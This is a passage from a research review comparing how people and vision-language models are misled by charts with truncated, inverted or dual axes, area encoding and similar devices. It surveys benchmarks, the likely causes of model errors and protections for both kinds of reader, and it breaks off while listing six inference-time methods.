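The study had no control group, and participants did not use the tool entirely as it would work in practice. The software read vertical-axis labels correctly only 36% of the time, so the researchers loaded accurate data themselves where extraction was unreliable. The study shows that people can understand and use this kind of help, but not how much it would protect them on the open web.

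### At the design stage: linters

A linter is a program that checks a chart against design rules and warns the designer about problems. Draco, for example, does not allow bar charts whose axis starts above zero, and VizLinter both detects and corrects flaws. If the designer accepts the correction, readers never see the misleading feature, so they don't need any special skill or effort to avoid being misled by it.

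Designers may not accept a linter's advice, however. Lo and colleagues point out that many linters give only a written warning, without explaining the problem clearly or showing where it is. In the second experiment in *Why Change My Design*, also with 125 people, they explained what was wrong with various charts and proposed changes. Participants accepted a little over 60% of the proposals, and again no way of explaining was significantly better than the others. These participants had no stake in the charts, whereas a designer who wants to mislead can ignore the warning.

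Linters also cannot catch the false stories that Lisnic and colleagues found attached to well-drawn charts on Twitter. A linter's rules usually don't account for a chart's purpose, so it may flag a truncated axis that makes an important change visible.

### What each protection assumes about the reader

The argument that models need different protections depends on what human protections correct in the way people read charts. Only the Dutch team specified in advance which phase of reading each correction was meant to affect. For the other corrections, the phase listed in the table is inferred from how they work.

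| Protection | Phase of reading it targets | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and training examples | The slow phase, by showing what to check | They can remember the lesson and have time to apply it |
| Marks on the axis | The slow phase, by drawing attention to the axis | Their attention is limited, and they overlooked the truncation |
| Cues and warnings | The slow phase, by prompting a closer look | They were in a hurry, but can read the chart properly if prompted |
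| Guardrails | Both, by adding comparisons that the chart lacked | They will notice the added data and know how to use them |
| Accurate replacement | The fast phase, by giving a new first impression | Very little at first, but any lasting benefit depends on memory |
| Linters | Neither, because the designer removes the misleader | Nothing about the reader, but the designer must cooperate |

The assumption behind marks and warnings is only partly true even of people. Correll and colleagues' participants had read the axis, so reminding them to read it would have corrected little. Replacing the chart helps however the reader was misled, and it had the largest immediate effect in the Dutch experiment. The best-supported protection for people is therefore also the one that depends least on how people read charts.

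### Do protections help only people who are already sceptical?

Nadib and colleagues object that no protection of this kind will work unless the viewer is already sceptical and also trusts the protection. They note that corrections usually arrive after a chart has spread, and that people often keep relying on a claim after a clear retraction. People who want to believe a chart's message may also reject a corrected version.

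The objection is strongest against tools that a reader has to start, because somebody who sees nothing wrong with a chart has little reason to right-click on it and ask for an analysis. Participants in the ChartChecker study used the tool because the researchers had asked them to, and two of them lost trust in it after noticing inaccuracies in the extracted data.

It applies less to protections that people see without asking for them. The Dutch team did not select participants for scepticism, yet participants' ratings still fell when they saw a correction. The immediate effect was larger for people with lower graph literacy, so the corrections did not help only expert readers. Guardrails are also shown to everyone, though participants in Lisnic and colleagues' study often missed or misunderstood them.

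But none of these results shows what happens when a correction contradicts something the reader wants to believe. The Dutch team avoided political and other heated topics, and the survey showed the correction to every participant. On social media, people can scroll past a correction or dismiss its source. The experiment shows that corrections can change the impressions of people who look at them and have no strong reason to resist, a narrower group than the people who see misleading charts.

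## Whether models and people are misled by the same charts

The argument for protecting models and people differently assumes that different things mislead them. Tonglet and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models charts that earlier researchers had tried on human readers. Other researchers have compared error patterns chart by chart, or tested newer models on larger sets of charts. Models have quickly become much better at reading charts, so each result applies mainly to the generation of models tested. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025.

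### Average accuracy

In their first experiment, Tonglet and colleagues tested 18 models released in 2023 and 2024 on their 143 questions about misleading charts. The models answered 25.6% correctly on average, the score expected from random guessing. On the 124 questions about sound charts, they averaged 23.4 percentage points higher. The 2026 version of the paper adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 39.9%, the highest in the group, and raised the average to 26.4%.

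Human scores exist for two of the three parts of the misleading set, CALVI and CHARTOM. The table compares them with the average scores of the 18 models. The last column is accuracy on misleading charts divided by accuracy on sound ones.

| Test | Viewers | Sound charts | Misleading charts | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | People | 80% | 39% | 49% |
| CALVI | Models | 51% | 24% | 47% |
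| CHARTOM | People | 89% | 49% | 55% |
| CHARTOM | Models | 47% | 21% | 45% |

People scored higher than models on both kinds of chart, but they lost more points to the misleaders, about 40 compared with about 27 for models. Both groups lost roughly half of what they had scored on sound charts. This comparison is rough, because a model that cannot read charts still gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck. Still, these averages suggest that the models were worse at reading charts in general and only slightly easier to mislead.

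The models may have been misled by the charts even though their score was equal to chance. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, correctly answered 56.2% of the multiple-choice questions about non-misleading charts but only 19.1% of those about misleading ones. Guessing would have scored 31.3%, so something was drawing the model towards wrong answers. Tonglet and colleagues also had three mid-sized models write out their reasoning on 30 misleading charts. They traced 47 of the 58 wrong answers to the chart's misleading feature and the other 11 to faulty arithmetic.

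The average includes some models that could hardly read charts. TinyChart and ChartGemma, two small models trained for charts, answered fewer than a quarter of the questions about sound charts correctly, so their failures on misleading charts are weak evidence that the misleading features fooled them. At the other extreme, GPT-5, released in 2025, still scored about 34 points lower on misleading charts (55.9%) than on sound ones (89.5%). Its score on misleading charts is above the human averages for CALVI and CHARTOM, although the set also contains 42 real charts that have no human score.

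The models did best on those 42 real charts, with an average of 33.5%, partly because they remembered some of the facts. Tonglet and colleagues picked out 22 questions about these charts that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. A misleading chart about a well-known event can fool a person who doesn't know the facts but not a model that does, even if the model reads the chart no better. This difference would disappear for data too recent for the model to have learned.

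### Area encoding and dual axes

Tonglet and colleagues base their conclusion about protections on how accurately people and models answered questions about particular kinds of misleading charts. When charts encoded values as areas, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and the 18 models answered 5.6% correctly. With dual axes, people scored 16.1% and models 35.4%. Some kinds were hard for both, including charts with 3D effects, missing data or overplotting, in which crowded marks hide part of the data.

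The area figure comes from five charts. Eighteen models each answered five questions, and five of the 90 answers were right. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average to 7.4%, which means it got two of the five right. The 86-point gap is too large to be explained by chance variation in the models' answers, but five charts are too few to establish whether the cause is area encoding or something else those charts have in common. The dual-axis figure comes from eight charts. Overplotting, missing data and inappropriate pie charts are represented by one chart each, so a score of 0% means only that every model got one question wrong.

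Such charts might share a question format. All eight ranking questions concern 3D effects, so a model that is bad at ranking will seem vulnerable to 3D effects. The 19 models in the later version also did badly on questions with free-text answers, getting only about 14% right on average when the chart was sound. A misleader that appeared mostly with free-text questions would therefore seem highly misleading even if it had no effect. The scores for each misleader cover only misleading charts, so they don't show how the models would have done on sound versions of the area charts.

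Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a 2023 model, did better than people on multiple-choice questions about bubble charts, which show some of their values as areas. This is also some evidence against a general inability of models to read areas, but it isn't conclusive, because readers can answer some questions about a bubble chart from the positions of the bubbles.

The models' 35.4% on dual-axis charts is close to the 31.3% expected from guessing on the set's multiple-choice questions, whereas the human 16.1% is far below it. If most of the dual-axis questions are multiple-choice, people were drawing the false conclusion that the charts suggest, and many models may not have understood the charts well enough to draw any conclusion. When Tonglet and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B write out the data behind the eight dual-axis charts, every table was wrong. People and models would still differ,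 but the difference might not last, because a model that learned to match each line to an axis might start to make the human mistake.

The human percentages for both misleaders come from people who read CHARTOM's charts, while each model average covers all the charts with that misleader in the combined set. The human readers may not have seen some of those charts.

### Ratings of paired charts

The second experiment's result fits less well with the argument. The 18 models rated the four pairs of charts from an earlier study of human readers, and the misleaders shifted the models' ratings about as much as they had shifted people's, though the models gave slightly higher ratings overall.

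For the models, the shift was statistically significant in the two pairs with a truncated axis, one of bar charts (p = 0.005) and one of line charts (p = 0.01), but not for bubbles that did not match their values or for a 3D pie chart. Truncated axes, the misleader with the best evidence in people, therefore also changed the models' impressions. But with only four pairs, the experiment could have missed large differences on other misleaders, and an average over 18 models can hide that some shifted a lot and others did not shift at all.

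### Correlations between human and model errors

Verma and colleagues' correlations avoid some of these problems because they compare people and models item by item, without sorting the charts into small groups. On CALVI, GPT-4V's error pattern correlated with the human one at 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.50), against a noise ceiling of 0.99. GPT-4V was the most human-like of the eight models on this test when unusable answers counted as wrong. All eight models date from early 2024 or before.

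When the researchers left out unusable answers, the closest match to people was Pix2Struct, a very small model, at 0.51. On the misleading charts for which it gave usable answers, it was almost exactly as accurate as people, but on the normal charts it was 42 points less accurate. A close match can mean little, since a viewer that reads carefully enough to resist misleaders as well as people do should not have so much trouble with normal charts.

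The low correlation on CALVI is strong evidence that people and these models found different charts hard. It is weaker evidence that different things deceive them, because GPT-4V did not resemble people much on ordinary charts either. Its correlation with people was 0.38 on VLAT, which contains no misleading charts, 0.34 on the sample from ChartQA, and between 0.21 and 0.55 on the other three tests. The mismatch on CALVI may come mostly from a general difference in how they read charts. The CALVI correlation also includes the test's 15 normal charts, so the correlation on the misleading charts alone may be lower.

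Newer models have different error patterns. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, Yang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 107 questions from Verma and colleagues' tests that GPT-4V had got wrong in every trial, including 25 from CALVI. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by roughly 20 to 40 points, depending on the test, though the CALVI questions remained among the hardest. GPT-4V's correlation of 0.31 is therefore a poor guide to how closely a model from 2025 or later resembles people.

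Yang and Chen also examined the one question on a short graph-literacy test that GPT-5 consistently failed. The official answer was 25%, and GPT-5 answered 24%, which was closer to the bar's actual height but was marked wrong because the test accepted only an exact match. This kind of scoring lowers the correlation between the model's results and people's even when nothing has misled the model.

### Larger sets of paired charts

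Mahbub and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of charts for each of eight kinds of misleader, which provides far more data on each kind. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the Deception Scores of four of these models. A score of 0 means the misleader caused no extra error.

| Misleader | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) |
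|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Chart type that does not suit the data | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Bubbles out of proportion to the data | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Confusing map colours | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Stretched or flattened chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
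| 3D pie or donut chart | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| All eight | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The Claude model appears as 3.5 Haiku in one passage of the paper, but as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the list of models and the tables. That passage reports significant effects for seven of the eight misleaders, which matches the results for Haiku 4.5.

Inverted axes misled most models far more than any other misleader did. On the seven-option scale, a model that mistakes a moderate increase for a moderate decrease is off by four options, so Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 2.19 could come from reading slightly more than half of the charts upside down. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever made this mistake. The scale accounts for part of the difference between misleaders, because misjudging the size of a difference usually produces a smaller error than getting its direction wrong.

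Dual axes had little effect on any of the ten models, which agrees with Tonglet and colleagues' finding that models handle them comparatively well. Wrongly sized bubbles had a moderate effect, much smaller than the near-total failure on the five area charts. The two misleaders differ slightly, because Mahbub and colleagues made the bubbles' radius proportional to the data, which exaggerates differences, while the usual problem with areas is that people underestimate them. Mahbub and colleagues tested no people, so their results cannot show whether people would read these charts differently.

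A model's results can also change with the test. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the test, with a different set of 800 pairs and mostly different models. Stretching or flattening a chart significantly changed the answers of nine out of ten models in that version, but of only one in the 2026 study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested both times, was significantly affected by stretched charts, inverted axes and truncated axes in 2025. In 2026 it was significantly affected by unsuitable chart types, but by none of those three. The team had added new subtypes of misleader between the studies, and Google may have updated the model. Whatever the cause, knowing that a misleader fooled a model on one set of charts was not enough to predict what would happen on another set by the same team.

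Results for 3D charts vary even more. 3D effects made almost no difference in Mahbub and colleagues' study, in which models compared slices of pies and donuts. In *ChartAttack*, which used bar charts and often asked for exact values, they cut models' accuracy by 31 points on the main test set and by 55 and 61 points on two others. A claim such as "models are vulnerable to 3D effects" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of chart and the question, and the same is presumably true of "people are not misled by area encoding".

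### Charts chosen because they fool models

*ChartAttack* tested both models and people. A language model made charts misleading in ways that seemed likely to cause a wrong answer to a given question. Nineteen models then answered the questions. Most were from 2025, but they included Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026. On the main test set, the misleading versions reduced accuracy by 17.2 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in a middle group of models that lost between 12 and 21 points.

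The human study had 48 participants in two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about 25 non-misleading charts and did about equally well. One group then saw 30 more non-misleading charts and scored 88.3%, while the other saw misleading charts and scored 71.9%. The difference of 16.4 points is close to the models' average loss.

That similarity is hard to interpret because of how the researchers had assembled the underlying collection of charts:

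1. A program applied 11 kinds of misleader to sound charts according to fixed rules.
2. Three models answered the same question about the sound and the misleading version of each chart.
3. The researchers kept a case only if most of the three models were right about the sound version and wrong about the misleading one, and if their wrong answers largely agreed.

The selection kept only 17.9% of the 139,095 candidates. Misleaders lowered the three models' accuracy by 10.4 points before this selection and by 71.1 points after it. The selection also determined which sound charts and questions were in the final tests, and which examples the language model could imitate. It did not determine the exact images, because the final tests used newly generated misleading versions, and they were also run on newer models.

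Testing only charts that are known to fool a model can make the model look easier to mislead than a person when the two are equally vulnerable. Suppose that a model and a person are each fooled by 30 of 100 misleading charts, and that whether a chart fools one is unrelated to whether it fools the other, so nine charts fool both. If researchers keep only the 30 charts that fool the model, the model will fail on all of them and the person on nine. The model will look more than three times as easy to mislead. If researchers keep only the charts that fool the person, the person will look easier to mislead by the same margin.

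CALVI and CHARTOM may have the opposite bias, because their makers had human readers in mind. A collection designed around one kind of viewer can miss misleaders that affect only the other kind, so neither type gives a fair comparison of how vulnerable models and people are overall.

People's 16-point loss in *ChartAttack* shows that some charts chosen because they fool models also fool people, so the two groups' weaknesses are not entirely separate. It doesn't show that those weaknesses overlap more than they would by chance, since in the invented case the person also failed on nine of the 30 charts. To find that out, the researchers would have had to measure people's loss on charts that did not fool the models.

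The study also does not provide a breakdown of how each misleader affected people, which could be compared with the models' results. People saw between one and five charts of each kind. The statistical analysis estimated one effect of misleading charts across all 11 kinds, so the low odds of a right answer it reports for dual axes apply to both groups of participants. Those odds may only mean that the two questions about dual-axis charts were hard.

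The researchers also checked whether models gave the wrong answer each chart was meant to produce. On the main test set, only 29.5% of the models' new errors matched it. The criterion was strict, because a numerical answer had to be within 5% of the intended one, but many models may still have been confused by the charts without being misled in the expected direction. For people, the researchers report only how many answers were right, so it is unclear whether people gave the intended wrong answer more often than models did.

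The results from before the selection are better suited to a comparison, and for truncated axes they look similar to the results for people. Truncation did not reduce the three models' accuracy (63.5% on sound charts and 63.8% on truncated ones). Yet in Tonglet and colleagues' rating experiment, a group of older models rated the difference as larger when the axis was truncated. Correll and colleagues found that people also entered the values correctly but overrated the change. The two model results come from different models and charts, so the parallel is only suggestive. A fair test would ask the same model for both the values and an impression of the difference.

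### How much models differ from one another

Models differ from one another in average accuracy at least as much as they differ from people. Scores on Tonglet and colleagues' misleading charts range from 16.1% for InternVL2.5-2B to 55.9% for GPT-5, a spread of about 40 points. The average model from 2023 and 2024 scored 15 points below people on CALVI and 28 points below them on CHARTOM.

Much of that spread is between older and newer models, but models of the same generation also vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, have overall Deception Scores of 0.10 and 0.42. Most of that gap comes from inverted axes. Without them, the two models would score 0.09 and 0.17.

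Model size does not explain the differences in any simple way. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model had a lower Deception Score than the 32-billion-parameter version, probably because it read the sound charts badly too. In *ChartAttack*, the smallest InternVL-3.5 model lost 15.8 points of accuracy and the largest lost 26.6, but the larger models had more correct answers to lose. Larger models generally lost a smaller share of the answers they had got right on the sound charts.

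Whether models fail on the same charts as each other is less clear. None of these studies correlates one model's errors on misleading charts with another's, so their results can't be compared with Verma and colleagues' human correlations. The Deception Scores suggest some similarity between models, since eight of the ten score about 2 or more on inverted axes and all ten score 0.25 or less on dual axes. But these scores are averages over 100 pairs, so two models with the same score could still fail on different pairs.

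The premise that different things mislead models and people is therefore only partly true. Models from 2023 and early 2024 struggled with different charts than people did, and memory protects models from some charts that could fool a person. The evidence that particular misleaders affect the two differently is much weaker. For dual axes, larger studies give some support to the results for models, but the results for people come from a single test. The contrast on area encoding is based on only five charts. None of the comparisons that include people tested the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Fable. If a single model's weaknesses can change as much between tests as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, a protection designed around the misleaders that fooled earlier models may not suit later ones.

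## Why models and people make different mistakes

The argument for separate protections depends on why viewers misread charts, while test scores show only which charts they misread. Five causes could make models and people err on different charts. Models may rely on printed numbers where people rely on lengths and slopes. They may also answer from remembered facts, follow chart conventions without checking the axis, or lose fine detail when they encode the image. People have limited attention and time, while a model can spend more computation on a hard question. Experiments directly support some of these causes, and the others are inferred from patterns in the scores.

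### A reader of labels and a reader of heights

Two imaginary readers illustrate what the first cause predicts. One uses only printed numbers, and the other only heights and slopes. Both see the earlier bar chart of 82 and 86, whose axis starts at 80 and has numbers at 80, 85 and 90. They also see a line chart with high values at the bottom and axis numbers every 20 units. Its line goes from 40 to 60, so it slopes downwards. Each chart comes in two versions, one with the exact values next to the bars or points and one without.

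| Chart | Question | Reader of labels | Reader of heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated bars with printed values | How many times the first value is the second? | 86/82, or about 1.05 | 3 |
| Truncated bars without printed values | The same | 85/80, or about 1.06, from the nearest axis numbers | 3 |
| Inverted line with printed values | Did the value rise or fall? | It rose | It fell |
| Inverted line without printed values | The same | It rose, if the reader matches both ends of the line to the right axis numbers | It fell |

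The reader who goes by heights ignores printed values. For the reader who goes by labels, they mainly help with questions about exact amounts. Without them, this reader reports 80 and 85 instead of 82 and 86 but still thinks the difference is small.

In Mahbub and colleagues' 2026 tests, inverted axes misled most models badly, while truncated axes had much less effect. A model that read only the labels would have resisted both distortions, and one that read only the heights would have fallen for both, so the models fit neither description. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference, since a model can answer a question about a trend from the slope alone but has more reason to look up the values when comparing two bars. People don't fit either description, since Correll and colleagues' participants typed in the right values and still overrated the change.

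### Printed numbers and labels

When a bar in a chart is labelled "86", a language model can copy the number almost directly into its answer. Without the label, it has to find the top of the bar, match it to the axis and estimate its position between two axis numbers.

In *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o relies on the values printed on charts by drawing the same small datasets with and without them. Removing the values cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 53.4% on bar charts, from 72.6% to 42.8% on line charts and from 75.1% to 41.2% on scatter plots. Nothing else about the charts changed, so the drop shows that GPT-4o relied on the printed values.

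The researchers also blanked out small regions of 100 bar charts, one at a time, to see which regions affected a model's answer. When the charts had no printed values, the open model InternVL2 used the relevant regions in 86 charts but gave the wrong value in 34 of them. With printed values, it used the relevant regions in 92 charts and was wrong in only 13. The model therefore failed more often at turning a bar's height into a number than at finding the bar.

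Two small models have read unlabelled charts accurately, which counts against this cause. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B each correctly answered about 97% of 5,932 questions about the exact heights of bars. To see what the models relied on, the researchers took pairs of charts that differed only in the height of one bar. They copied part of a model's internal state from its run on one chart into its run on the other, and measured how far its preference moved back towards the answer for the first chart. Copying the state for the area around the top of the bar restored 78% to 94% of the preference, compared with 33% to 49% for the unchanged body of the bar.

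These models can clearly read heights, at least on plain charts whose axis starts at zero, so the claim that models cannot read shapes is too strong. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that printed numbers make the task much easier for GPT-4o. But the models Zhang and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unclear.

Current models have a related weakness in that they often attach a label to the wrong part of the picture. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) demonstrated this with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value, as on a hiking map. Two closed lines, one inside the other, surrounded a marked point, and each had its value printed on it. The researchers asked whether the point was higher or lower than its surroundings, and the two versions of each plot differed only in where along the lines the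 values appeared. The number nearest the point belonged to the inner line in the control version and to the outer line in the conflict version.

| Model | Accuracy, control version | Accuracy, conflict version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

The question has two possible answers, so GPT-6 Luna's 21% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model was consistently using the nearest number as the value of the inner line. Misreading the digits does not explain the drop in accuracy. Eight open models did well enough on the control version for a clear comparison, and in seven of them the drop remained even on plots where the model had copied out both numbers correctly. The drop also appeared on weather charts and on scatter plots with named groups.

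Two of the researchers took a blind version of the test and gave the right answer 107 times out of 108. They are not typical map readers, but the result suggests that the placement of a correct label can mislead a model without misleading a careful person.

### Remembered facts

Remembered facts helped models with some of Tonglet and colleagues' real charts. When a chart's figures are new or surprising, memory can mislead models into reporting outdated or expected values that the chart contradicts.

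In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer from a chart or from memory by using charts that contradict well-known facts, such as one in which South Korea has more people than China. On ordinary charts, both sources give the same answer, so a high score doesn't show which one the model used. If a chart shows random data, a wrong answer could come from misreading the chart or from trusting memory over it. The researchers adapted 48 questions from VLAT. Each had one answer that matched the chart, another that matched the facts and an option to skip, and most also had other wrong answers. Fifteen models answered every question 120 times, with the options in varying order.

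Two control conditions tested each model without the conflict. One replaced the meaningful names in the chart with neutral placeholders, to test whether the model could read the chart. The other asked the question without a chart, to test whether the model knew the fact. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Chose the chart's answer, names hidden | Chose the chart's answer, names shown | Chose the factual answer, names shown |
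|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 90.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 79.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.1% | 38.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 33.3% | 54.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.8% | 17.5% | 57.8% |

Qwen3-VL-32B could read most of the charts when the names were hidden, but when the names were shown, its answers matched barely half as many. Poor chart reading alone would explain little of this drop, so reliance on memory is one of the best-established of the five causes.

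Lee and colleagues combine the results into an index that allows for differences in chart reading and knowledge. For each question,

$$VF = \frac{\text{chart's answer, names shown}}{\text{chart's answer, names hidden}}, \quad FA = \frac{\text{factual answer, with chart}}{\text{factual answer, without chart}}, \quad \text{index} = \frac{VF-FA}{VF+FA}$$

where each quantity is the rate at which the model gives that answer, after a correction for guessing. Suppose a model gives the chart's answer 20% of the time with names and 80% without them, so *VF* is 0.25. If it gives the factual answer 72% of the time with the chart and 96% without it, *FA* is 0.75 and the index is −0.5. An index of −1 means that the model always favours the facts, and +1 means that it always favours the chart.

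Averaged over all the questions, the index ranged from −0.59 for Grok 4.20 to +0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five models clearly favoured the facts and four clearly favoured the chart. For the other six, the confidence intervals included zero. All 30 people who took the same test favoured the chart. They chose its answer 61% of the time and picked the factual answer less often than they would have by guessing.

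The chart's answer was false in the real world, so following the chart is not always safer. Someone who wants to know what a chart shows needs a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a forged chart about a familiar topic would probably fool that model more easily than it would fool Grok 4.20. Lee and colleagues suggest that models which favour facts might suit settings with many misleading charts, though they did not test this. They asked for direct answers and used the lowest reasoning settings, so the models may rely less on memory when they reason through a chart.

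### Learned conventions

Most line charts put high values at the top, so a model trained on them could learn that a rising line means growth and apply that rule without reading the axis. It would then report the wrong direction when the axis is inverted.

In the 2025 version of their test, Mahbub and colleagues found that inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Both charts in each pair showed the same data in the same style, so the inversion must have caused the errors. The models may have been following a learned convention, or they may have looked at the axis and misread it. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for the values at both ends of the line as well as the trend. If it gave the right values but still called a rise a fall, it would be following the convention. If the values were wrong too, it would be misreading the axis.

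In Niu and colleagues' tests, two models used chart axes, though less reliably than other parts of the chart. In one set of chart pairs, the researchers changed the axis scale so that the same bar height stood for a different number. A model that ignored the axis would have given the same answer both times, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for both charts in 72% of pairs and InternVL3.5-8B in 85%. Both models did so in about 95% of pairs when the researchers changed the bar's height, the legend or the category labels instead.

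Relying on conventions may not distinguish models from people, because people's first impression of a chart also depends on conventions. The two would differ only if one group checked the axis more often or read it more accurately.

### Loss of visual detail

The language model cannot recover detail that the image encoder has lost. If such losses were the main cause of errors, the encoder's output should lack the correct information whenever a model answers wrongly.

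*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in three open models, using simple scatter plots with up to 16 points. The researchers trained small classifiers, called linear probes, to work out a point's coordinates from a model's internal state. The probes were always right when they used the image encoder's output, but less accurate with the language model's internal state. LLaMA-3.2 listed the coordinates correctly 91% of the time for the simplest plots and only 20% for the most crowded ones. Much of the loss therefore seems to happen when information passes from the encoder to the language model.

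A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model can use it. These points also sat on a coarse grid of whole numbers, so the result doesn't show that encoders preserve tiny print or very small gaps. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also separated the two stages and concluded that the encoder remained a critical bottleneck even after training had made the language model better at extracting information. The two studies used different models and methods, so the stage where information is lost may vary.

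Enlarging the image is another way to test for lost detail. When Kawakatsu and colleagues doubled the size of their contour plots, accuracy on the conflict version rose from 59% to 84% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 48% to 63% for Claude Opus 5.5. At the larger size, both models still did worse on the conflict version than on the control version, as did all seven open models that had shown a significant drop at the original size. Lack of detail probably explains some, but not all, of the two commercial models' errors.

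*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) described how an earlier generation of models failed at basic visual tasks. Its title no longer fits, because six leading models all perform well on challenging tests of recognition, fine discrimination, counting and visual reading, according to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026).

Other tests from 2026 still find large gaps between models and people. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak at visual tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three annotators all answered correctly. Models needed only one right answer in three attempts to solve a question, but the best of the eight tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions and only 27.5% of the counting questions.

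These results are compatible, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models already answered well. GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% is its score on the remaining questions, so it doesn't mean that the model fails a third of all easy visual tasks. Such scores also don't show what causes an error, since the same wrong count could come from the encoder, the language model or the connection between them.

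### Attention, time and computation

Verma and colleagues list the mental work that chart reading is thought to require, including quick visual judgments and calculations that must fit within limited working memory. A person in a hurry may skip the calculations, but a model can write down every value before it answers.

Models often do better when they write more before answering. Lee and colleagues compared direct answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a description of the chart, then the values, then the calculation. On charts with random data, GPT-5.5 improved from 66% to 88% and Grok 4.3 from 34% to 72%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80% to 73%. In another test, they told Qwen3-VL-32B to put facts before the chart whenever the two conflicted. Its typical answer grew from 7 tokens (pieces of text) to 212, but it followed the chart more often. The researchers suggest that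 checking for a conflict made the model describe the chart, which then influenced its answer, but they haven't confirmed this explanation.

Extra computation did not solve every problem. When Kawakatsu and colleagues let Qwen3.8 27B write up to 24,000 tokens, it still tended to use the nearest label. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models at their highest effort settings on 85 problems, with tasks such as counting enclosed regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9, while three people averaged 96%. Longer reasoning may help more when a model has extracted the right information from the image and needs to combine it than when the information is wrong or missing.

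The evidence about models comes from experiments, but the claim that attention and time explain people's mistakes is mostly inferred. A direct test would give people different amounts of time with the same misleading charts. If their errors stayed the same, lack of time could not be the main cause. Correll and colleagues' results suggest that inattention is not the whole explanation.

### Which differences may fade

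Errors with inverted axes are probably one difference between models and people that will disappear as models improve, since Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly made them in Mahbub and colleagues' 2026 test. Difficulty with unlabelled bars may disappear too. Niu and colleagues' small models could already read simple ones, and Yang and Chen found that GPT-5 avoided many of GPT-4V's chart-reading errors. They also found that rewording the prompt made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the model itself.

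Making models larger may not be enough to reduce their reliance on memory. Lee and colleagues tested three Qwen3-VL models using an index on which lower values mean more reliance on memory. The smallest model scored +0.05, while the two larger ones scored −0.50 and −0.36. All three recalled about 63% of the facts when asked without a chart, so greater knowledge does not explain why the larger models relied on memory more. Newer commercial models mostly followed the chart, which suggests that training, as well as size, affects how much a model relies on memory.

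Differences that come from human limits will remain no matter how good models become. A model that reads every axis correctly would still differ from a person who has two seconds to look at a chart on a phone.

Models' tendency to use the nearest label may outlast their other weaknesses. It affected some of the strongest models of November 2026. When Kawakatsu and colleagues trained two open models on 20,000 questions about contour plots, the error largely disappeared from new contour plots in three of four training runs, but it remained on scatter plots and maps of real terrain.

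## Human protections tried on models

If errors with different causes need different protections, protections that help people should often fail on models. Researchers can test this prediction by trying the same kind of protection on both, even if they don't know the causes. The third experiment by Tonglet and colleagues comes closest to such a test, but it was designed to find out what helps models and included no people.

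One study tested six inference-time methods, which are protections applied when a model is used, without further training. It tested them on Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B, three mid-sized open models that had all scored slightly below chance on misleading charts.

### The six methods

1. Warning: the researchers added a message to the prompt that described the misleader in the chart. All charts with the same kind of misleader came with the same message.
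2. Extracted axes: the model first wrote out the chart's axis labels. It then answered the question with this text and the image in front of it.
3. Extracted table: the model wrote out the data behind the chart as a table, a step called table extraction, and then answered with the table and the image.
4. Table and axes: the model received both texts and the image.
5. Table alone: a separate language model that takes only text, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the question from the extracted table. This is called table-based question answering.
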